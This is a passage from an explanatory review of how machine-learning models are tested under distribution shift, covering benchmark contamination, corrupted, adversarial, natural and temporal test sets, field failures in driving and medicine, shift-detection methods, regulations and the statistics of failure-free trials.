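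Other studies compare questions that a model has memorized with questions that it hasn't. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on multiple-choice medical questions that they could reconstruct. Those questions may also be easier. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) controls for this better by altering riddles so that the old answer no longer applies. Models that recalled more of a riddle were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. The lower success on altered riddles would be hard to explain if recall were only a sign that a riddle was easy.

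### Which tests stay new?

Adversarial inputs are the most resistant to this problem because the tester searches for new ones against each finished model, so the exact inputs can't have been in its training data. Adversarial training can still expose a model to attacks like those in the test, and a saved collection of attacked images loses its novelty over time like any other fixed test set.

Data published after a model was trained stay new only until the next training run. In October, *Priced Guidance* (2026) reported how well Claude Opus 5 could describe research papers from their titles alone. The model averaged 87.9 out of 100 on papers from November 2025 and 52.6 on those from December. A test built from papers published in early 2026 would therefore suit that model, but perhaps not its successor. Testers have to keep collecting data, and they should run older models on each new set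 as controls.

A tester can renew a corrupted test set by applying the same distortions to unpublished photographs. This prevents a model from recalling the answers, but distortions such as blur remain as familiar as before. New distortions solve that problem for a while, but they can be less realistic, as LAION-C shows. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but its images are public and could still end up in training data.

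Fixed natural sets and exams are the most exposed, since anyone can copy a public question and its answer onto another web page. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, keeps its test set private and publishes only examples that are not in use. A private test set is harder for outsiders to check, and it isn't fully private if testing a company's model means sending the questions to the company's servers. Some extra GSM1k problems were held back in case this caused a leak, and the GSM1k paper promised that the whole set would be published by June 2025 at the latest.

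Generating new questions automatically is faster than commissioning them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could guess missing parts of questions, which is a sign of memorization. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on the generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, perhaps because the generated answer options followed a pattern.

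## Where do the four kinds overlap, and what do they miss?

Some test sets belong to two of the four kinds at once, and several common causes of failure belong to none.

### Unmodified photographs that a model got wrong

ImageNet-A is the best-known overlap between natural and adversarial shifts. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, then filtered them with two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a photograph if the networks classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then allowed each type of mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, to appear at most 15 times, and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit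 on repeated mistakes cut those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80. The finished set has 7,500 images.

ImageNet-A is both natural and adversarial, because its photographs are unaltered but were selected using ResNet-50's mistakes. DenseNet-121, a network that played no part in the filtering, scored about 2% on them, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The low score suggests that the two networks share weaknesses, since DenseNet-121 would have scored close to its usual accuracy if its mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's. It does not predict accuracy on new photographs from iNaturalist, because the filter had already removed 89% of the dragonflies. People can still recognize most of the images, with Hendrycks and colleagues estimating human accuracy at about 90%. They found that models often rely on the background,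 for instance by associating snow with shovels.

A model's score on ImageNet-A also depends on how it compares with ResNet-50, the model used to filter the images. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2. They describe a similar case in language with Swag, a filtered test of common sense. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Fast progress on a filtered set may therefore mean mostly that new models make different mistakes from the model used as the filter.

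The four kinds overlap because testers decide separately whether to modify the data and whether to select inputs based on a model's errors.

| | Chosen without regard to a model | Chosen because a model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A, the worst frame in a stretch of video |
| Modified | ImageNet-C | PGD images, worst-case fog |

Taori and colleagues' video tests are a clearer case of overlap between natural and adversarial shifts than ImageNet-A, because the tester finds the worst frame separately for each model. Mohseni and colleagues' list of attacks includes worst-case fog, where a search picks the fog pattern that does the most damage. Ordinary simulated fog is a corruption, so fog can be either a corruption or an attack.

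### Older apps from another collection

Zhang and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on apps from 2017. They counted AndroZoo apps from 2018 and 2019 as temporal shift and apps from the Drebin collection as natural shift. But Drebin's 5,560 malicious apps date from August 2010 to October 2012, according to the project's website, so they are about four to seven years older than the training apps. That gap is much larger than the gap for either temporal set.

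The detector scored 84.5% on the pool that included Drebin apps and about 96% on each temporal pool. The source and the date changed together in the Drebin pool, so the gap doesn't show that a new source does far more harm than the passage of time. The share of malware may have changed too, which would add label shift. Because the Drebin apps are older than the training data, the result also doesn't show how the detector would perform on apps several years newer than that data.

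Two more tests would help separate the causes. One would run the detector on AndroZoo apps from 2010 to 2012, which changes the date while keeping the source the same. The other would use 2017 apps from another collection, so that only the source changes. If the detector did about as badly on the old AndroZoo apps as on Drebin's, age would be the more likely explanation.

### Conflicting uses of "natural"

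Papers differ in what they call "natural". Taori and colleagues count corruptions as synthetic shift, not natural. Li and colleagues (2026), who developed the DuFP ranking method, write that corrupted data "captures natural distribution shifts caused by environmental factors". A few lines later, they use "natural test inputs" for the unmodified inputs they mix with attacked ones. Mohseni and colleagues call changes in weather and lighting natural perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues use "natural" for film reviews that an attack has altered.

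This difference in terminology can mislead someone who compares claims across papers. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy on ImageNet-C. In the DuFP paper's terms, it improves robustness to natural shift. Taori and colleagues concluded that existing methods did little or nothing for natural shift, so a reader could mistake the new method for a breakthrough. It may not improve accuracy on new photographs, since robustness to corruptions was a poor guide to robustness on ImageNetV2.

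The mistake could also lead to bad decisions. A hospital might read that DuFP works under natural shift and use it to decide which X-rays from a new clinic to label. But the study tested clean, corrupted and attacked inputs, none of them from a new source. Readers can tell what a study tested more reliably from the name of the test set than from the name of the shift.

### Does the right answer really stay the same?

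Zhang and colleagues class all four kinds as covariate shift, which assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed. This is hard to check because P(y|x) can only be compared for inputs that occur in both datasets, and two photographs almost never have identical pixels. For images, the assumption therefore means that people would label the old and new pictures by the same rule.

Tables of records are easier to check, because many people share the same age band, education and occupation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used a method that weights the old and new records until their inputs match. Any difference in accuracy that remains must come from changed answers. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the old and new data, its weight in the matched data is proportional to

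p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here is an invented example, in which a model predicts whether a worker earns more than $50,000.

| | Share of old data | Share of new data | Share after matching | Accuracy, old data | Accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 80% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Farm workers | 20% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 64%. On the matched mixture, accuracy is 80% with the old answers and 70% with the new ones. Changed answers therefore account for 10 of the 22 points lost, and the changed mix of workers accounts for the other 12. A type of worker found only in the new data would get no weight in the matched mixture, so the method would count errors on that type as input shift.

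Liu and colleagues applied this to census and traffic data. For seven cases, the table gives the drop in accuracy and the share of that drop due to changed answers. R² measures how well accuracy on the old data predicts accuracy on the new data across many versions of 22 algorithms.

| Task | Change | Drop (points) | Due to changed answers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
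| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last case by resampling Californians by age. The changes of place are all natural shifts in the usual sense, but most of the lost accuracy comes from the same inputs having different correct answers. The likely reason is that census records leave out relevant information, such as the state of the local economy, so two managers with the same record may earn very different amounts in California and Puerto Rico. Accuracy on the old data was also a poor guide to accuracy in the new place, unlike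 in most of the image tests that produced the "accuracy on the line" pattern.

Changed answers caused more than half of the drop in 87% of 169 pairs of old and new datasets (the paper's introduction gives 80%). This doesn't mean that most shifts in tables are concept shifts, because Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a drop of more than eight points. The pairs also come from just seven settings, so many share the same old data. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, last revised in August 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that changed answers are the most common type. In that version, methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

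One remedy is to add the missing information. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three census datasets. Its method uses a language model to turn each record into numerical features, and can add facts about the place to make up for missing variables. If the added facts help, P(y|x) varies less between places because x contains more of what determines y.

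For corrupted images, the assumption that P(y|x) stays fixed mostly holds, since people labelled the clear originals. It fails when the corruption makes two classes look alike. If fog hides the top bar of a 7, the image may match one that was always labelled 1 in the training data. The correct label is then uncertain, although the test set still lists it as 7.

The same exception applies to attacked inputs, whose P(x) also depends on the model, because a search against another network would produce different inputs. The usual correction, reweighting old examples, therefore has no fixed distribution to match.

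Under natural shift, whether the correct label changes depends on the data. Liu and colleagues consider such changes less likely for images and text, because the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. That is reasonable for Zhang and colleagues' digits, but less so for their customer reviews. A very short review can need a different label in a new setting, since "completely unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's brakes.

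Liu and colleagues' only case of temporal shift supports the assumption fairly well, since just 13% of the drop from 2010 to 2017 came from changed answers. Android apps are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues note that a small change in an app's feature pattern may flip its classification. Different apps can also have the same list of features, so if most apps with a given list were benign in 2017 and malicious in 2019, P(y|x) has changed. A tester could check for this by comparing the labels of apps with identical lists across the two periods.

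### Causes of failure outside the four kinds

Zhang and colleagues fill one gap by testing label shift separately. For example, they made 34% of the digits zeros, but made sevens, eights and nines only 2% each. They don't test concept shift. A tester could do so by relabelling old inputs under a new rule, for instance after a website changes its policy on abusive comments.

The four kinds also leave out tests for false cues. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives many examples from language processing. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first. Writers of the training data often created contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "never", so a model can do well by looking for those words and ignoring the first sentence. In a collection of *New York Times* articles used to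 train summarizers, 88.6% of the reference summaries came from the first half of the article, so a model can learn to ignore the second half.

To expose such cues in film reviews, researchers had people edit each review just enough to reverse its meaning. A model that relies on the unchanged words will give the old answer. These edits change the correct label, whereas corrupted and adversarial tests modify an input but keep its label, so this test belongs to none of the four kinds. It is still one of the most direct ways to find out whether a model uses the right evidence.

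The four kinds also miss rare subgroups, which may be present in an ordinary test set but hidden by the average. The language survey cites research in which accuracy at spotting toxic comments was worst for harmless comments associated with Black people. But a small drop in performance on a subgroup test isn't always reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five common datasets and tested them on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. They compared each model's error with the lowest error that the same type of model could achieve on the smaller group, and found little difference. The relation between inputs and answers was apparently similar across those groups, so the results are weak evidence of how models perform on groups for whom it differs.

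Some inputs have no right answer among the model's classes. For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. ImageNet includes triceratops, for example, and ImageNet-O includes the tyrannosaur. A good model should be less confident about such images, so accuracy is the wrong measure. (Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a shift in the label distribution, which is not the same as a change in how often the known classes occur.)

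*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tests whether software that detects unknown classes also detects other unusual inputs. Its benchmark, BROAD, has five types of unusual input: new classes, attacks, corruptions, computer-generated images, and photographs that show objects from two or more classes. The last type matters because a security system could label an image of a knife and a hat as "hat" and treat the scene as safe. The table shows scores for three detectors applied to a vision transformer, where 100 means perfect separation from ordinary images and 50 is no better than guessing.

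| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 |
| Highest class probability | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |

ViM is excellent at detecting new classes but barely better than guessing on attacks. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far the network's internal activations lie from those for training images, is the best of the three on attacks and corruptions. But it scored 26.1 on the mixed photographs, which means it usually rated them as more normal than ordinary ones. A firm can't assume that a detector that works for one type of unusual input will work for another.

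### Rival ways to sort shifts

Other researchers sort shifts by different properties, which suit different tasks.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Main categories | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds | How testers get the data | Corrupted, adversarial, natural, temporal | Planning and costing tests |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Type of error, then type of safeguard | Generalization, distributional and adversarial error | Finding missing safeguards |
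| Language survey | Research tradition and how the data are made | Adversarial examples, new domains, dataset biases | Finding false cues |
| BROAD | What an alarm should detect | Five types of unusual input | Testing alarms |

Mohseni and colleagues pair their three types of error with three safety strategies: designs that engineers can inspect or verify, training for better accuracy and robustness, and error detection while the system runs. A team that has trained its model on noisy images but cannot detect unknown objects would see that it lacks the third strategy. The scheme is less useful for designing a test suite, because blur, seasonal change and ImageNet-A all count as covariate shift.

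The language survey has a heading for dataset biases, which the four kinds lack, but it has no heading for time. It includes typing errors among adversarial examples, though most are accidental. Like Zhang and colleagues, it treats all shifts as covariate shift, but it advises caution about that assumption.

None of these schemes suits a system whose actions affect the data it receives. A delivery robot that turns left sees different streets from one that turns right. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, address such systems, which learn by acting and receiving rewards. They ask which of five parts of the process changed:

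- the situation in which the system starts
- how its sensors turn the situation into an observation
- how its hardware and software carry out its decision rule
- how the world responds to its actions
- how it earns rewards

Shifts also differ in whether they happen between training and use, during operation, or both. Obstacles that always move one square at a time change position without causing a shift, but there is a shift if they start to move two squares at a time, because the way the world responds has changed.

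By the same logic, new data that result only from the system's own learning are not a shift. If the robot learns a better route and reaches unfamiliar streets, neither the streets nor the sensors have changed. Excluding such data keeps causes and effects separate, but a tester still needs data from those streets because the robot may fail there.

One of their examples shows why observations alone can be a poor guide to what changed. Suppose a robot starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but a fault mirrors the camera's picture. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so anyone who monitored only how often each picture appeared would see no difference until the robot began to move.

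Wibowo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in simulation and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which part changed, with none performing best under every change. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the sensors or in how the system carries out its decisions. They therefore argue that anyone who claims a system is robust should name the changes tested.

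The same rule would make the four kinds less misleading. A tester can record the source and date of the data, any modifications, any model used to select inputs, and the evidence that the labelling rule stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' Drebin set would then be described as unmodified apps from a different collection, with malware four to seven years older than the training data, instead of just "natural".

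## Do the tests predict performance in deployment?

Checking how well a test score predicts errors in deployment requires the same system's score before release and its error rate afterwards. A precise description of the test set is not enough. Outsiders rarely have both figures, so most field evidence shows what kinds of failure occur and only occasionally how well a test predicted them.

### Driving in fog, glare and snow

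Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes a car under a driver's supervision, using cameras as its only sensors. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, it did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla analyzed the crashes and found that an update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine.

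In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this stage typically precedes a recall.

A corruption test measures how often a model makes errors on degraded images, but not whether the system detects the degradation. NHTSA is investigating this second kind of failure in Tesla's FSD. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to warn the driver. Detection distances are more useful than severity levels from one to five because an engineer can compare them with stopping distances. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, so it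 will hit a stationary car that the system first detects at 50 metres.

We can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes alone, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in fog. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but a crash rate for fog would also require mileage by visibility.

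Crash records for automatic emergency braking allow a better comparison. For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA linked equipment records from nine manufacturers to police reports from 16 states. The system should make a car less likely to run into the one ahead, but it shouldn't affect how often other drivers hit that car from behind. The struck cars therefore show roughly how common the equipment is on the road. If a is the share of striking cars with the system and b is the share of struck cars with it, the implied reduction in crashes is

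1 − [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the partnership's figures.

| Condition | Striking cars with the system | Struck cars with the system | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Fog or smoke | 19.9% | 33.0% | 50% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

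These reductions are crude because they don't adjust for differences such as the driver's age. An earlier study by the partnership put the overall reduction at 49%. The records also don't show whether the system was switched on, and not every system in them necessarily uses a deep network. The 50% estimate for fog or smoke is based on only 1,138 striking cars and has a margin of error of about nine points, so fog may have made no difference, but snow and ice clearly did. PARTS suggests that poor grip or impaired sensors could be responsible. If grip is the main cause, the system may have detected the car ahead and braked early enough to stop on a dry road, and no test on images could have predicted the crash.

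The crash records show little difference between wet and dry roads, but a track test of similar systems gave a worse result for rain. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance Impeded* (2021) reports that in simulated rain, test cars travelling at 35 mph hit a stopped vehicle in a third of runs, and cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time. AAA, the American motoring organization, simulated moderate to heavy rain, whereas a road can be wet after a drizzle. A test at one severity may be accurate for heavy rain but greatly overstate the danger of an average wet day.

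A system can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond unsafely. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The system would have passed a test of whether it recognizes floodwater. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. While it developed a permanent fix, it restricted where and when its cars operate if there is a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

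Simulated and real conditions can also give very different error rates. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that got 21.6% of words wrong in recordings with real background noise and 42.6% wrong with simulated noise. People got 11.8% and 31.3% wrong, so the simulated set was harder for both. A forecast of the system's error rate in real noise based on the simulated set would have been about twice the actual rate.

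### How real attackers evade detectors

Phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, often evade detectors by refusing to load for them. *TraceScope* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of a tool that examines suspicious links. An organization's email security analysts submitted 111 links, of which 71 (46 phishing and 25 harmless) were suitable for comparing the tool with other detectors. Eighteen of the 71 were live but blocked the other detectors' crawlers. Those detectors never received the pages, so their robust accuracy on altered pages was irrelevant for these links. *PhishLumos* (2025) found that automated tools also often failed to retrieve phishing content from links that Japan's national computer security team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025.

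Attackers who hide malicious code in shared software packages disguise it, but they make limited use of the disguises that researchers test. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) trained a detector on packages altered with its own set of disguises, then ran it on newly published packages. This adversarial training brought only a small improvement on the new packages, which the paper attributes to the difference between its disguises and those attackers use.

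For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites an argument that the most practical attacks are "blind" changes, made without knowing or querying the detector. Under the definitions used here, a blind change is closer to a corruption than to an adversarial input, because the attacker doesn't search for the model's weaknesses. A test with fixed, simple modifications may therefore predict how these systems perform against today's attacks better than a PGD test does.

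Deployed systems can still be vulnerable to stronger methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers fooled Magika, a Google model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each file to the right malware detector. Evidence about real attackers is also biased towards those who failed, because a firm can count only the attacks that someone eventually noticed. Adversarial tests help estimate what a skilled attacker could do, but they are a poor guide to how often current attackers succeed, which also depends on how much effort attackers make and whether they have easier routes.

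### New hospitals and later years

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a statistical model simpler than a neural network, but it provides one of the clearest comparisons between a developer's performance figures and results in use. The developer built it using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

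The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

The hospital and the time period both changed, so the shift was both natural and temporal. The researchers and the developer may also have defined sepsis differently, which would account for some of the gap. Testing the model on past records from Michigan would have revealed the problem before any doctor received an alert, which is the best argument for testing at each new site.

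Deep networks for medical images can lose accuracy in the same way. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training sites, and networks could tell almost perfectly which site an X-ray came from. A network could therefore score well on the held-out X-rays partly by recognizing the hospital. This study, like the Camelyon17 comparison in *WILDS*, used archived images, so it measures how well a network transfers between hospitals, not how using it affects patients.

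The evidence that temporal tests alone predict performance in deployment is weaker. The long-term malware results come from archived apps and research detectors, whereas security firms keep updating their detectors. There seems to be no public case of a developer using a drift matrix to forecast a system's decline and later comparing the forecast with errors measured in deployment.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

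A hospital may want to estimate a model's accuracy on new X-rays that it can't label. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced a method for this, called average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The tester uses labelled examples from the old source to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new inputs above that threshold.

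Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on the old X-rays, and its confidence is below 0.70 for 10% of those X-rays. If its confidence is below 0.70 for 25% of the new X-rays, its estimated accuracy on them is 75%. The method assumes only that the share of low-confidence images still equals the share of errors, even if the low-confidence images aren't the ones the model gets wrong.

That assumption fails when a model makes new errors with high confidence. Unfamiliar subtypes, such as new breeds of dog, lowered a ResNet-50's confidence much less than equally harmful corruptions did, so a method that works for blurred images could overestimate accuracy on new breeds. Attackers can also search for inputs that the model misclassifies confidently.

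Another method compares the answers of two models. They can't both be right when they disagree, so if they disagree on 20% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. This minimum holds under any shift, including an attack. But agreement doesn't set a maximum on their error rates, because two models trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. The agreement line gives an estimate of accuracy, but only where the accuracies of many models also follow a line.

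Like any check that uses only unlabelled data, these methods miss a pure concept shift. If doctors change the definition of a disease while the X-rays stay the same, detecting the loss of accuracy requires new labels.

### A detected shift may be harmless

Firms can also monitor whether their data have changed at all. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to do this with labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The method that worked best overall uses the classifier's own output:

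1. Run the classifier on a sample of old inputs that it did not train on and on a sample of new inputs, and record the probability it gives to each class.
2. For each class, compare the old and new probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
3. Report a shift if any class has a p-value below 0.05 divided by the number of classes.

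For example, suppose the probability of "ship" is below 0.1 for 88% of old images but 70% of new ones, a gap of 0.18. With ten classes and 200 images in each sample, any gap above about 0.17 counts as a shift, but with 10,000 images in each, a gap of 0.025 is enough.

The researchers tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, altering 10%, 50% or all of the new images. The table gives the share of trials in which the method reported a shift.

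| Change to the new images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| FGSM attack | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The method detects large changes well but is slow to detect a missing class, which is a form of label shift. Failing to detect faint noise matters little if the noise doesn't affect accuracy.

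Some of the shifts the method detected were harmless. In one test, the old data showed 100 objects photographed from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The method correctly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. It even detected a shift between MNIST's training and test sets, where the sixes are drawn at slightly different angles. With enough data, even a trivial difference between two datasets produces a low p-value, so a low p-value is evidence of a shift but doesn't measure its harm.

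To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then labelled the inputs it most confidently identified as new. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. They found that this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Poor accuracy on these inputs is a warning sign, but it doesn't estimate the model's average accuracy because they aren't a random sample.

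Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a later method that looks for changes more likely to matter. It sets confidence thresholds on old data, calculates how many inputs should pass each one, and raises an alarm if too few of the latest inputs pass. They report performance equal to or better than earlier methods with about 100,000 times less computation, because the detector doesn't reprocess the old data for each check. The method depends on confidence, so it can miss confident errors.

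Attackers complicate monitoring further. Rabanser and colleagues did not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers together with their drift detectors and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector. A firm that relies on both should therefore test attacks against the two together, since testing the classifier alone doesn't show whether the detector would flag an attack.

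### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes (adversarial examples). The article sets no minimum score and prescribes no specific test. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

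Carmakers also follow ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken camera. They follow ISO 21448 for hazards from the limits of a system that is working as designed, such as a camera blinded by the sun.

| Rule | Corrupted | Adversarial | Natural | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Implied by errors in the environment | Named in Article 15 | Article 10 requires data suited to the place of use | Consistent performance over the system's life, with monitoring after sale |
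| ISO 21448 | Covered, including weather | Outside its scope | Partly, through unfamiliar driving scenarios | Partly, through monitoring in use |
| ISO 26262 | Only when a fault is the cause | Outside its scope | Not addressed | Not addressed |

ISO 26262 bases the required safety level on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a person could control it. Lohn points out that driver-assistance systems benefit from the third factor because a person can take over. The FSD crashes show that this benefit is fragile, since a driver warned immediately before impact has almost no control. A safety forecast that relies on the driver therefore has to include the timing of the warning.

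### How many trials would be enough?

Safety-critical industries aim for failure rates far below the error rates in most of the tests described so far. In Lohn's rough conversion, the strictest automotive level corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours, and the strictest aviation level to one in a billion hours. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make one error in a thousand hours. Lohn concludes that AI has a reliability problem even on in-distribution data.

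The comparison is too harsh as a forecast of accidents. A car can misread one frame and correct itself a tenth of a second later, and Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build reliable systems from less reliable parts. But this works only if the parts fail independently. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses would then fail together once in a million uses. If fog disables both in one use out of 2,000, they fail together about 500 times as often.

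Lohn is more optimistic about out-of-distribution data. In an experiment with five image networks, ten types of degradation and ten strengths of each, accuracy mostly fell gradually as the images got worse. If that holds for a given system, a tester can estimate its accuracy at an intermediate strength from the results at weaker and stronger ones. The experiment gives weak support for forecasts about untested types of shift and no support for forecasts about attacks, where a change too small to notice can reduce accuracy to zero.

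There is also a statistical limit, which would apply even to a system that never failed a test. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
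| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

Many test programs can therefore show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. For a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, the same rule requires 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night about 34 years. If the software changed during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

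The trials must also be independent. Applying ImageNet-C's 75 corruption settings to 40 photographs produces 3,000 images, but a model that can't recognize one of the objects may fail on all 75 copies. The sample size for estimating how often the model fails on new scenes is therefore closer to 40.

The bound holds only for data like those tested. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 trials, or 2%, took place in fog, all without failure. Those 60 trials rule out only failure rates above about 5% in fog. If the rate were just under 5% and fog made up 20% of driving the next winter, the overall failure rate could approach 1%, ten times the limit the tester thought the trials had established. An attacker could raise the failure rate further by choosing the rare inputs that fail every time.

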